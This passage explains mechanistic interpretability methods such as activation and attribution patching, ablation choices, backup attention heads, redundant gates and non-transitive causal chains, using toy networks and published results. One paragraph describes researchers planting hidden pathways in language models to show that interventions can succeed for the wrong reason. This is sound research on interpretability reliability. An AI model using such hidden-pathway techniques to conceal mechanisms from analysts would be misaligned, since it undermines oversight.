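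Denoising can also make an important component look irrelevant. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings back the answer, because its clean value already includes the head's work. Restoring the head alone does not, because "Peace" is still corrupted. Noising identifies both components, because corrupting either one disrupts the answer.

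### Estimating effects from slopes

Exact patching is slow. As *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) points out, the number of runs grows with the number of prompts multiplied by the number of components, so a thousand of each takes about a million runs. Attribution patching avoids this by estimating the effects from derivatives:

estimated effect = slope of the score × (replacement activation − original activation)

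A single backward pass through the network gives the slopes for every component. As in the example networks, an effect estimated from these slopes can be badly wrong where the output levels off. The estimate also depends on which run the slope is taken from. In the OR-like network, removing a1 has an effect of 0.117, but the estimate is 0.010 using the slope at a1 = 1 and 0.420 using the slope at a1 = 0.

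The size of the errors in real models was unclear until *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared the estimates with exact patching. The paper averages the error over the five components with the largest true effects and gives it as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the names task, a model must complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the right name, in this case "Mary". In the years task, it must predict a later year than the one in the prompt.

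| Model and task | Attribution patching | Correction in five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-2, years | 44.1% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 64.4% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 3.5% | Too slow |

Across all 14 combinations of model and task, attribution patching's error ranged from 7 to 69 per cent. In GPT-2, one attention head that helps the model detect repeated names ranked seventh by true effect but 27th by estimated effect. The error came mainly from how the rest of the network responded to the change, and the curvature of the patched unit's own function barely predicted the error.

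Zhang and Wang's correction adds a second-derivative term. For one activation that changes by δ, the estimate becomes M′δ + ½M″δ², where M is the output score. For a1 in the AND-like network, the true effect is 0.762. The slope alone gives 0.420, and the corrected formula gives 1.060, which is more than y can fall. Splitting the change into five equal steps and applying the formula at each gives 0.779. The same overshoot occurred in Pythia-410M on the names task, where a single-step correction raised the error from 22 to 47 per cent.

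Zhang and Wang also suggest distrusting an estimate when the added term is more than 0.3 times the size of the original estimate. This ratio is about 1.5 for a1 in the AND-like network and 2.0 in the OR-like one. On Pythia-410M, the threshold flagged 89 per cent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the flagged estimates were that far off. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, instead use a small number of exact results to correct the remaining estimates. They caution that accurate effects for single components do not guarantee that a circuit built from them will reproduce the behaviour, because testing the circuit changes many components together.

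### Averaging the slope

Integrated gradients reduces the saturation problem by averaging the slope at several points between the reference value and the actual value. For a1 in the OR-like network, averaging the slope at the midpoints of ten equal steps gives an effect of 0.116, which is almost exactly right. With enough steps the method is exact for a single activation, but ten steps were far too few in the factual task. The method is also slow. Zhang and Wang estimate that applying it separately to every attention head of an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 25 days per task on one graphics processor.

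A version that needs fewer runs moves the whole input gradually from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, so that the same runs serve every component. It multiplies each activation's total change by its average slope along the way. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, object that an activation may not change at a steady rate. Suppose the slope is 2 during the first half of the path and 0 during the second, and the activation stays at 0 until halfway and then rises to 1. This version gives a score of 1, although the output was insensitive to the activation while the activation was changing. Wu and colleagues use conductance, which multiplies each slope by the change at that point, and gives 0 in this example.

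When several variables change together, integrated gradients divides the total change in the output among them. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues criticise the result in *Neural Network Attributions* (2019), using the function y = ab with a reference value of 2 for both variables. If a is 3 and b is 5, a receives about 3.5 of the total change of 11. If a is 3 and b is 100, a receives about 51 of 296. They call this misleading because a has the same value and the same reference value in both cases. But lowering a from 3 to 2 would lower y by 5 in the first case and by 100 in the second, so a did have a larger effect in the second case.

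The disagreement is partly about whether to measure effects on one occasion or in general. Chattopadhyay and colleagues wanted a general measure, and defined the average causal effect of setting an input xi to α as

E[y | do(xi = α)] − baseline

The average causal effect of setting an input xi to α is the average output with xi set to α, while the other inputs vary as usual, minus a baseline. The baseline is the average of that first term over all the values xi could take. The paper that introduced this measure describes it as the first known method built from causal principles for attributing a network's output to its inputs, and it already gave causes a size and a sign. Suppose input a2 is on half of the time and input a1 can take any value from 0 to 1. The average causal effect of a1 being 1 is then 0.205 in the OR-like network and 0.234 in the AND-like one. These effects are much closer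 together than the removal effects of 0.117 and 0.762, because the average includes the cases where a2 is off.

### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, takes another approach to saturation. It replaces a language model's layers of ordinary units with a transcoder, a separately trained network that approximates those layers using features that are easier to interpret than individual units. The result is an attribution graph for one prompt. According to the documentation for *circuit-tracer*, a program that draws these graphs, the arrows give the direct effect of each active feature and input word on other features and on the output logits. Error nodes represent whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce.

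Ameisen and colleagues make the effects easy to calculate by holding parts of the model fixed. According to the blog summary *Paper of the Day*, they freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on the others, and the factors that rescale activations between layers. Every interaction between features is then linear, so the slope gives the exact effect and nothing saturates.

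The approximation is in the replacement model instead. If changing "manager" to "managers" would make an attention head draw on a different word, the graph leaves that effect out. The transcoder is also imperfect. Another summary, Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, reports that the largest replacement model predicted the same next word as the original on only half of the prompts. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) accordingly says the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps. Researchers still have to check a graph by changing features and seeing whether the output responds as expected.

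### How far the results depend on the settings

Even exact patching gives different numbers for different output scores. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability of an answer by one percentage point or by 40, depending on how likely it already was. Accuracy is cruder, since it ignores every change that doesn't alter the model's top answer and attributes the full effect to whichever component does alter it. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the difference between two logits, because the contributions of a language model's components to the logits are mostly additive. This score can mislead in denoising experiments, where the corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer, so a patch that merely damages the model can look as if it helped the right one.

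The type of ablation matters at least as much. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) retested a well-known circuit for the names task in GPT-2. The usual test ablates everything outside the circuit and measures how much of the model's preference for the right name survives. The original paper reported 87 per cent. Miller and colleagues varied whether they ablated whole components or only the connections between them, whether the replacement was an average or an activation from another prompt, and whether they ablated at every word. The scores ranged from below 0 to above 100 per cent.

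The score even depended on whether averaging came before or after division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 100 per cent, but averaging the percentages for each prompt gives 137.5 per cent.

These results are compatible with the effects being real. Miller and colleagues also studied a tiny network with a known program, in which one connection carries only the position of each character. Replacing its activation with one from another prompt has no effect, because the positions are the same in every prompt. Replacing it with zero destroys the position information. Both results are correct. The first measures the connection's contribution to the difference between prompts, and the second measures its contribution relative to an activation of zero. A score is therefore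 incomplete without a description of the ablation, much as a claim about influence is incomplete without a range.

Effects also vary from prompt to prompt. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured the exact effects of connections in GPT-2 and found that the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half of its average. When they estimated the effects with attribution patching, the standard deviation was often larger than the average, so the estimates added variation. They conclude that a component's effect is "a volatile random variable rather than a fixed property".

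This is a little misleading, since the exact effect on any one prompt is fixed and the variation comes from how the network handles different prompts. Researchers can still measure the average accurately. If the standard deviation is half the average, 1,000 prompts give a standard error of only 1.6 per cent of the average. But more prompts would not remove the systematic errors that saturation causes in attribution patching.

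The circuits that researchers build from these scores are less stable. When Méloux and colleagues repeatedly redrew the prompts from the same dataset, two circuits shared on average 56 per cent of the connections that appeared in either. Changing the method could make a bigger difference. They tried seven combinations of settings on the years task with a small Llama model. Six of the resulting circuits reproduced the model's answers about equally well, with error rates of 19 or 20 per cent, but their overlap with a typical circuit ranged from 9 to 100 per cent.

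Rewording the prompts had less effect in Méloux and colleagues' experiments, where the circuits overlapped by 80 per cent on average. Wu and colleagues found that, in GPT-2, prompts about singular and plural verbs fell into two groups of sentence patterns, and circuits from different groups had almost no overlap. The two findings don't directly conflict, because Méloux and colleagues did not reword prompts for the verb task. They also averaged over many prompts before choosing a circuit, whereas Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt. Averaging over several sentence patterns could easily hide differences in how a model handles them.

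Some of the variation between prompts comes from dividing by small numbers. Suppose the full model's score changes by only 0.01 between the clean and corrupted prompts, and the circuit's changes by 0.21. The circuit appears to recover 2,100 per cent of the behaviour, although the two changes differ by only 0.2. Wu and colleagues found that the worst percentage scores usually came from prompts like this, where the full model's score barely changed. This may also explain why Miller and colleagues saw scores of tens of thousands of per cent on a few prompts. Reporting the raw change in logits as well would make such cases obvious.

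### Activations that no input produces

Patching can put a network into a state that no prompt would produce. If an activation is 1 for singular nouns and −1 for plural ones, its average is 0, which may not correspond to any noun. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, report that other researchers had rejected both zeros and averages as replacement values for this reason and used activations from real prompts instead. But the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that even a real activation, taken from a clean run, may be incompatible with the corrupted context around it.

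Patching copies a unit's value from one state of a network into another. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that enough patching will eventually produce unnatural activations, unless the natural states form a box aligned with the units' axes. For example, suppose the natural activations of two units fill a disc of radius 1 around zero. Copying the first unit's value from (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. The paper also reports that three common intervention methods produced unnatural activations in real models.

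Many of these states are harmless, because their unusual features don't affect the later layers. Others activate pathways that the network never normally uses. For example, unit c in the variant of the OR-like network affects y only when c is above 2.5. If no real input raises c that far, setting it to 3 has a genuine effect, but that effect doesn't explain the network's ordinary outputs.

To see how often interventions mislead researchers by activating pathways a model does not normally use, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Liu and Chen then ran 1.4 million interventions and checked which of the successful ones depended on a planted pathway. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", common measures of distance from natural activations did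 worse than chance at identifying these misleading successes, which tended to be closer to natural activations than the other successes were.

A better test was to hold the later units within the ranges they have in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measure how much of the preference for that answer disappeared. This worked well when the pathway pushed individual units outside their usual ranges, but it was unreliable when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

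In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions depended on units outside their usual ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 per cent for one type of intervention on verb agreement. That intervention used a search for activations to patch, and Liu and Chen deliberately kept the search out of the part of the network's state that carried the genuine signal, so the 30 per cent is not an estimate for ordinary patching. The test would also have missed unnatural combinations of activations that were each within their usual range.

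The danger seems greatest when researchers search for whatever intervention works best. When Liu and Chen trained a search algorithm on models with planted pathways of the more visible kinds, between 81 and 100 per cent of its successes on the "he" or "she" task relied mainly on those pathways. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) defends ablation with averages on the grounds that unnatural activations should harm a model's performance far more often than they help it. This is reasonable when the replacement value is chosen in advance rather than found by search.

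Bleher's method avoids unnatural states by changing only the input. It is meant to show which links matter for particular inputs, rather than merely reproduce the wiring diagram. It lowers a chosen group of activations towards zero at equal rates, using the smallest change in the input that will do this. A link runs from the group to another neuron if that neuron's activation changes by more than a set margin. The method also records how far the group's activations fell before the change exceeded that margin, which gives each link a graded measure as well as a yes-or-no one. The links form a directed simplicial complex, which generalises a diagram of arrows to groups of three or more neurons.

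Bleher tested this on small networks that sort points into the four quadrants of a plane. In a network he designed by hand, the strongest links ran in both directions between the neuron for each quadrant and the two first-layer neurons that detect the signs of the coordinates. Intervening on a later neuron could not change an earlier one, so such a link shows that two neurons respond to the same feature of the input rather than that one acts on the other. Only 40 per cent of the links between pairs of neurons matched a connection in the network.

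The size of the complex is not good evidence of learning, because untrained networks produced complexes about as large as trained ones did. The method tests a group only if it has already found links among the group's members, so in the hand-designed network it missed the joint effect of two neurons that form an AND gate.

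## Redundant causes and broken causal chains under graded measures

Most patching experiments change one component at a time. The resulting score can be misleadingly low if another component could produce the same effect, or if the changed component's effects along different routes cancel out. These are old problems for binary accounts of causation, and measuring the size of effects does not fully remove them. It can help in some cases, because a rock that isn't needed to break a bottle may still break it into more pieces, and a graded measure can count that difference.

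Supporters of this objection can point out that networks are continuous, that researchers already measure effects of every size, and that Lewis's theory of influence allows for partial causes. Mueller replies that the problems remain in a different form. One neuron can strongly affect a second, and the second can strongly affect the output, while the first has hardly any effect on the output. And if several neurons all push a later one towards the same value, changing them one at a time gives each a low score, however much they matter together.

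Mueller also concedes that when several components of a network have the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so researchers can find each component by measuring its effect. As of 2024, nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, which would require a group of components that have the same effect whether all or only some of them are active. The known cases were of preemption, where a backup takes over after researchers remove the main component.

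Individual scores can get very low in the OR-like network. Suppose it has five active units instead of two, each with a weight of 4, and the same bias of −2. Removing any one unit lowers y by less than a millionth, and the five effects add up to about 0.000004. Removing all five lowers y by 0.881. The individual scores are graded and none is zero, but these units would be easy to miss in a long list. Measuring logits solves the problem here, because each unit contributes 4.

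Changing the output scale doesn't always help. Suppose two units feed a hidden unit h = 1 − max(0, 1 − a1 − a2), which is 1 if at least one of them is on and 0 if neither is. When both are on, removing either one leaves h at exactly 1, so its effect on h and on everything after h is zero on any scale. The slopes are zero too. Mueller's reply is therefore right that this can happen in a continuous network, but it takes experiments to find out how often it happens in trained models.

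### Backup heads

The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which traced how GPT-2 small completes the names task. Three of the model's 144 attention heads, the "name movers", copy the right name to the output. When Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of all three with their averages, the difference between the two names' logits fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads had compensated, and the eight with the largest effects became known as backup name movers. Four of these closely resembled the originals, but two copied the wrong name. Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups arose from dropout, a training technique that switches off units at random and so rewards a network for not relying on any one of them.

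In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) describe a similar finding from 2023. Thomas McGrath and colleagues observed that whole layers of Chinchilla, a 7-billion-parameter language model, compensated for the loss of other layers. They called this the Hydra effect.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the handover from name movers to their backups in GPT-2 small. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The more name movers they removed, the more the backups contributed. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. When they removed the name movers but held the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This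 is good evidence that the extra contribution from the backups was sustaining the behaviour.

The change was also gradual in Pythia-410M. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), a paper on why compression harms larger models more, removed ten retrieval heads one at a time. These heads retrieve information from the text. The backups' response grew, and heads that normally suppress copying did so less and less, until almost no suppression remained by the tenth removal.

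Not every search finds a backup circuit. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuits that four models use to represent whether something is animate, then repeated the search on what was left. The new circuits reproduced almost none of the behaviour. However, the search scored connections individually, so it could have missed a backup that was itself made of redundant parts. Outside language, *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) removed features from Geneformer, a model of gene activity in cells. Removing two related features together had 74 per cent of the sum of their separate effects, and for three features the figure was 59 per cent.

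### When effects do not add up

Patching in both directions shows how far a component's effect depends on the rest of the network. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, a paper that Mueller co-wrote, call the difference between the two results an interaction:

interaction = removal effect − addition effect

The removal effect of a1 minus its addition effect is 0.117 − 0.762 = −0.645 in the OR-like network and +0.645 in the AND-like one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured this difference for every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts. One name mover head had an addition effect of 2.575, the largest of the 144 heads, but a removal effect of only 0.294, which ranked twelfth.

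The interaction is zero if the component's effect and the effect of everything that bypasses it simply add. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that it must also be small when the two prompts produce similar activations, unless the later layers respond very unevenly. In GPT-2 small, rankings by removal and by addition correlated at 0.996 on verb agreement, where the prompts differ by one word. On the names task, where the corrupted prompt contains three unrelated names, the correlation was 0.51, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. Mueller's concession that effects often add up therefore fits some prompts much better than others.

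Heads with the same label could also behave differently. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the name movers, three of the eight "backup" heads kept about the same effect, another rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and one went from harming the right answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. Removing all 144 heads did less damage than removing only the 26 in the published circuit (3.68 logits against 4.75). The other 118 heads helped while the circuit was intact but favoured the wrong name once it was removed, a reversal that a single score for those heads would hide, however precise.

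### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, propose a way to find redundant connections without testing every combination. They describe how several sending components combine at a receiving one:

- **AND gate:** the receiver affects the output only if all the senders are present.
- **OR gate:** the receiver has its full effect if at least one sender is present.
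- **ADDER gate:** each sender makes its own contribution, and the contributions add up.

They built all three gates from a tiny network in which two heads feed one unit. Each head normally outputs 1, and x is the sum of their outputs. The AND gate is max(0, x − 1), and the OR gate is 1 − max(0, 1 − x), the same function as h. For the ADDER gate, max(0, x), they raised the second head's output to 1.5, so the gate outputs 2.5 with both heads, 1 or 1.5 with one, and 0 with neither.

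Heimersheim and Nanda pointed out that noising can miss the senders of an OR gate and that denoising can miss the senders of an AND gate. Both methods detect the senders of an ADDER gate, because each sender makes a difference by itself.

| Gate | Senders found by noising | Senders found by denoising |
|---|---|---|
| AND | All | None or one |
| OR | None or one | All |
| ADDER | All | All |

When an OR gate has two senders, a search may find neither or only one, depending on the method. Attribution patching scores each connection with all the others in place, so it finds neither. A greedy search permanently deletes each connection that seems not to matter. Once it has deleted one sender, the other becomes indispensable, so the search keeps whichever it tests last. Methods that learn a mask, a set of numbers that determine which connections to keep, also find one.

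Chen and colleagues therefore run both searches. They classify a connection as AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising does, and ADDER if both do. To check these labels, they removed one or two connections into the same receiver in GPT-2 small. For AND gates, removing two connections changed the output about as much as removing one. For OR gates, removing one had little effect. For ADDER gates, removing two had a much larger effect than removing one. These results support the labels, although connections were labeled OR partly because removing one alone had little effect.

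The main test measured completeness, which is whether a circuit includes everything important to the behaviour. Wang and colleagues had defined it by removing the same components from the circuit and the full model, then checking whether the two still behaved alike. Chen and colleagues more simply removed the whole circuit from the model and measured the damage. If the circuit leaves out a substitute, the model should still do fairly well. They tried three search methods on the names task, the years task and a task about choosing between words like "themselves" and "herself", with circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. Removing circuits found by the combined search did more damage than removing equally large circuits found by noising alone. The gap was largest for attribution patching, as expected from the gates.

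However, the circuits from the combined search were no better at reproducing the model's behaviour. We should expect this with an OR gate, since one sender is enough to maintain the behaviour. Chen and colleagues accept that their contribution is mainly theoretical.

They also ran each search with 30 random seeds and counted the connections on which pairs of circuits disagreed. The table shows how many fewer disagreements the combined search produced on the names task.

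| Connections in circuit | Greedy search | Attribution patching | Learned masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the growth to the larger number of OR gates in bigger circuits. But bigger circuits can also differ on more connections. Two circuits of 100 connections can differ on at most 200, and two circuits of 5,000 on at most 10,000. As a share of that maximum, the reduction for learned masks rises from 4.2 per cent in the smallest circuits to 5.1 per cent in the largest, while for greedy search it falls from 1.7 to 1.3 per cent. Redundancy seems to explain some of the variation between seeds, but these figures are weak evidence that it matters more in larger circuits.

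Redundancy can also produce several equally good circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that if two sets of connections with little overlap make nearly the same contribution to the output, then under certain assumptions each can preserve the model's accuracy. The theorem does not show that such redundancy exists, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports interchangeable circuits of this kind in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

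### Has anyone found simultaneous overdetermination?

The OR gates in GPT-2 small come close to what Mueller was looking for, but they could be cases of either overdetermination or preemption, and patching gives the same results for both. If Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, cancelling one throw leaves the bottle broken, and either throw alone would break it, whether the rocks hit together or Suzy's hits first. To tell the cases apart, a researcher must check whether both senders drive the receiver in a run without patching. Chen and colleagues found that the senders of an OR gate nearly always have the same function, as when several heads all detect repeated patterns. This makes overdetermination plausible but doesn't prove it.

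The labels also depend on a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.2, only denoising finds a1 in the OR-like network, so a1 is labelled part of an OR gate. With a cutoff of 0.1, both directions find it, so the gate is labelled an ADDER. The gate is also labelled an ADDER if the researcher measures logits. Chen and colleagues treat very small effects as zero and align the two searches by giving their circuits equal numbers of connections. The proportions they report also depend on the method. Greedy search finds nearly equal numbers of the three types, whereas learned masks find mostly ADDER connections.

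The evidence therefore establishes that noising misses substantial redundancy, at least in small language models, but not that exact, simultaneous overdetermination occurs in a large one. Chen and colleagues also found that ADDER gates contributed the most to the output, which supports Mueller's view that effects usually add up.

### The cost of testing every set

Testing pairs as well as single units would reveal an OR gate with two senders but not one with three, because removing any two of the three would leave the output unchanged. To be certain of finding every joint effect among n units, a researcher would have to test all 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of them.

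| Sets of heads in GPT-2 small | Number |
|---|---|
| Single heads | 144 |
| Pairs | 10,296 |
| Threes | 487,344 |
| All sets | About 2 × 10⁴³ |

Even the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit form about 67 million sets. At 1,000 runs a second, testing them all on a single prompt would take about 19 hours. Wang and colleagues sampled sets instead. Their tests with random sets and whole groups of similar heads suggested that the circuit was nearly complete. They then used a greedy search to look for the worst cases, and found sets whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, with a gap of up to 87 per cent of the original logit difference.

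Mueller recommends patching in both directions, which only doubles the computation needed to test single units. It can still fail when gates combine. Suppose the output is max(min(a1, a2), min(a3, a4)), which is 1 if a1 and a2 are both on, or if a3 and a4 are. If all four start on, turning any one off changes nothing, because the other pair is still on. If all four start off, turning any one on changes nothing either. Every unit scores zero in both directions, although together they produce the whole output. A greedy search that tests the units in order and combines both directions keeps a2, a3 and a4 but drops a1.

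To find backup components, Gong and colleagues remove a known set of components, then measure how much every other component's effect grows. They prove that the change in a component's effect equals the sum of all its interactions with the removed set, including those that involve three or more components. The method needs only about two runs per candidate on each prompt. On the names task, a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. The figure fell to 40 per cent when they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the result depended on which heads were removed and not just on the amount of damage.

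The method needs a good choice of which unit to remove first. In the four-unit example, removing a3 makes a1 and a2 indispensable, but the original scores give no reason to start with a3. The method also worked less well across four mechanisms in GPT-2 small, where the growth in a component's effect had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with how much of the repair that component carried out.

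### Chains with strong links and no effect

A different problem arises when one component affects another through a chain, because dependence is not transitive. It can hold for each link without holding from one end to the other. In an example from Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker would not have ducked without the boulder, and would not have survived without ducking, but would have survived if there had been no boulder.

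In *Causation as Influence*, Lewis defends the claim that causation is transitive. He considers conflicts in which Black makes a move, Red counters it, and the countermove wins the game for Red. Lewis concludes that Black's move caused Red's victory, much as historians trace a chain of events and say that the first caused the last. He suggests that people resist this conclusion partly because Black's move made no difference to who won. But anyone who accepts that Suzy broke the bottle already accepts that a cause need not make a difference to whether its effect occurs. By the same reasoning, the boulder caused the hiker to survive. A graded account must then assign the boulder a degree of causation, which the strength of the links does not determine.

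This is easy to see with two equations:

- B = 2A
- Y = 3B − 6A

Raising A by 1 raises B by 2, and raising B by 1 while holding A fixed raises Y by 3. Both links are strong, but A has no effect on Y, which is always 3 × 2A − 6A = 0. As in the boulder example, A's positive effect through one route exactly cancels its negative effect through the other.

Exact cancellation would be a coincidence in a trained network, but near cancellation also leaves A with little effect on Y. If the 6 were 5.9, raising A by 1 would raise Y by only 0.1. Mueller expects that dependence in neural networks will usually not be transitive. This seems too strong if any change in the output counts, because almost every activation affects the output at least slightly. It is much more plausible if only effects large enough to matter count.

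Some binary accounts can also detect the hidden routes. When A is 1, B is 2 and Y is 0. Halpern's 2015 definition lets an analyst hold B at 2 while setting A to 0, which makes Y equal to 6, so A being 1 counts as a cause of Y being 0 under this definition. The result shows that A affects Y along some route, but it doesn't measure the size of the opposing effects.

Chains can also break without any cancellation:

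- B = min(A, 1)
- Y = max(B, 1)

| A | B | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |

A changes B only when A is below 1, and B changes Y only when B is above 1. Setting B directly to 2 would raise Y to 2, but no value of A can do this. Units that replace negative sums with zero can compute both functions, so the example could occur in an ordinary network.

Lewis describes this kind of mismatch in *Causation as Influence*, where the changes A can make to B are not the ones that would change Y. Since he defines causation by chains of influence, A would still be a cause of Y on his theory, even though Y is 1 whatever A is. Mueller suggests that chains are safer when the middle variable is a bottleneck that every route passes through. B is a bottleneck here, but that is not enough, because A must also be able to give B the values that affect Y.

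### What slopes add

Knowing only that A affects B and B affects Y is not enough to determine whether A affects Y. Knowing the slopes of all the links is enough for very small changes, because of the chain rule of calculus. In the first example,

dY/dA = ∂Y/∂A + (∂Y/∂B) × (dB/dA) = −6 + 3 × 2 = 0

The slope of the output with respect to A is the sum of the contributions from every path from A to the output, and each path contributes the product of the slopes of its links. In the example, the slope is zero because A contributes +6 through B and −6 directly. A graded account has the advantage of showing that these effects cancel and by how much. If one of them had size 5.9 instead of 6, their sizes would add up to 11.9 but the net effect would have size 0.1, so more than 99 per cent would cancel.

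The rule also gives the right answer in the second example. When A is 0.5, the slopes are 1 and 0, so their product is 0. When A is 2, the first slope is 0. (When A is exactly 1, both functions have corners and no single slope.) Scores based on wider ranges would be misleading. B changes by 1 as A goes from 0 to 2, and Y changes by 1 as B goes from 0 to 2, so multiplying the two changes would suggest that A changes Y by 1. Slopes avoid this error because the chain rule uses the slopes of both links in the same state of the network.

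A network with ten hidden layers of 1,000 units has 10³⁰ paths between one input and one output. A single backward pass sums the contributions of these paths, but the total doesn't show whether any of them cancel. To find cancellation, an analyst can split the total by the unit each path passes through in a given layer. If every path crosses that layer, the 1,000 resulting contributions add up exactly to the total.

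Larger interventions have no comparable rule. Suppose B = A, C = A and Y = B × C. Raising A from 0 to 1 raises Y from 0 to 1. With A at 1, returning either B or C alone to 0 lowers Y by 1, so the two routes seem to contribute 2 in total. With A at 0, raising either B or C alone leaves Y at 0, so the routes seem to contribute 0. Integrated gradients averages the slopes between A = 0 and A = 1, which gives the correct total of 1, half through each route. But these contributions apply only to that change in A, and a change from 1 to 2 requires a new calculation.

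Slopes multiply along a causal chain because they describe tiny changes around one state. For the same reason, they can miss redundant causes. When both senders of the unit h are on, the slope for each is zero, which does not show that removing both would switch h off. Removing whole units can reveal the redundancy, but the measured effects do not multiply along a chain. No single graded measure solves both problems that Mueller raises.

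### Backups or counterweights?

Some apparent backups may really be cases of cancellation. Ahmad and colleagues had four models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. Instead of simply removing these core neurons, Ahmad and colleagues varied their signal by a dose λ. The normal value is λ = 1, the signal is absent at λ = 0, and at λ = −1 the neurons have the values they would take for the opposite answer. The contribution of a later component r to the answer was then close to a straight line:

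contribution of r = constant + γλ

A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, meaning that it opposes the core neurons in proportion to their signal. Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to each component's contributions at three doses predicted its contributions at two other doses with a median error of 9 per cent of the component's range. A backup that switched on only after the main signal disappeared should have produced a bend rather than a straight line.

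On this account, removing a core neuron also removes the opposing effect it normally triggers. Suppose a neuron adds 6 logits directly and subtracts 2 through a counterweight. Removing it lowers the output by 4 because both effects disappear. Nothing new has switched on to compensate, though someone who expected a loss of 6 might conclude that the network had repaired 2. The chain rule fully describes the change as the sum of two paths, one contributing +6 and the other −2.

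This explanation is convincing for the components that Ahmad and colleagues tested, but they studied one task and chose components that promote or suppress words related to truth. Their lines also level off at doses beyond −1. On the names task, seven of the ten heads they could test were counterweights of this kind. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* reports that in Pythia-410M, cutting only the direct links from the retrieval heads to selected backup heads did not reproduce the backups' response to full removal, so a simple direct counterweight cannot explain that response. The heads that suppress copying did respond to the cut, which fits the counterweight account better.

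### Succession features in Pythia 70M

Mueller illustrates the problem with causal chains using Pythia 70M, a small language model that predicts "4" after a list numbered 1, 2 and 3. Samuel Marks and colleagues had already mapped a circuit for this behaviour using sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that break activations down into more interpretable features. The circuit combined two mechanisms, one that copies earlier parts of the list and one that promotes the next item in a sequence. But the second mechanism began with a layer 3 feature that had no incoming connections.

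Mueller repeated the search but measured effects on that feature's activation instead of on the model's output. The new circuit showed how the feature arose. Features in the first layer detected particular numbers, those in the next detected sequences of numbers in any order, and those in the layer after that detected increasing sequences. A parallel chain of features detected commas in general, then commas in lists of numbers. The layer 3 feature therefore seemed to respond mainly to numerical order, and less to other sequences such as days of the week.

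The case shows that a search based only on effects on the output can leave out much of the explanation, but it does not show why the earlier features were missing. Their effects on the output may have cancelled, as in the first pair of equations, or shrunk at each step. If a feature supplies 30 per cent of a second feature's activation, and the second supplies 30 per cent of a logit, the first accounts for only 9 per cent of that logit even without cancellation. Comparing the contributions of the separate paths would distinguish cancellation from shrinkage.

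Including every local link would create other problems. The search covered nearly 600,000 features, and the new circuit included some that respond to numbers inside citations, probably because the test prompts contained many citations. Mueller suggests prioritising the features that most shorten a description of how the behaviour works, and using more varied prompts to filter out the rest.

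## From graded effects to a discrete explanation

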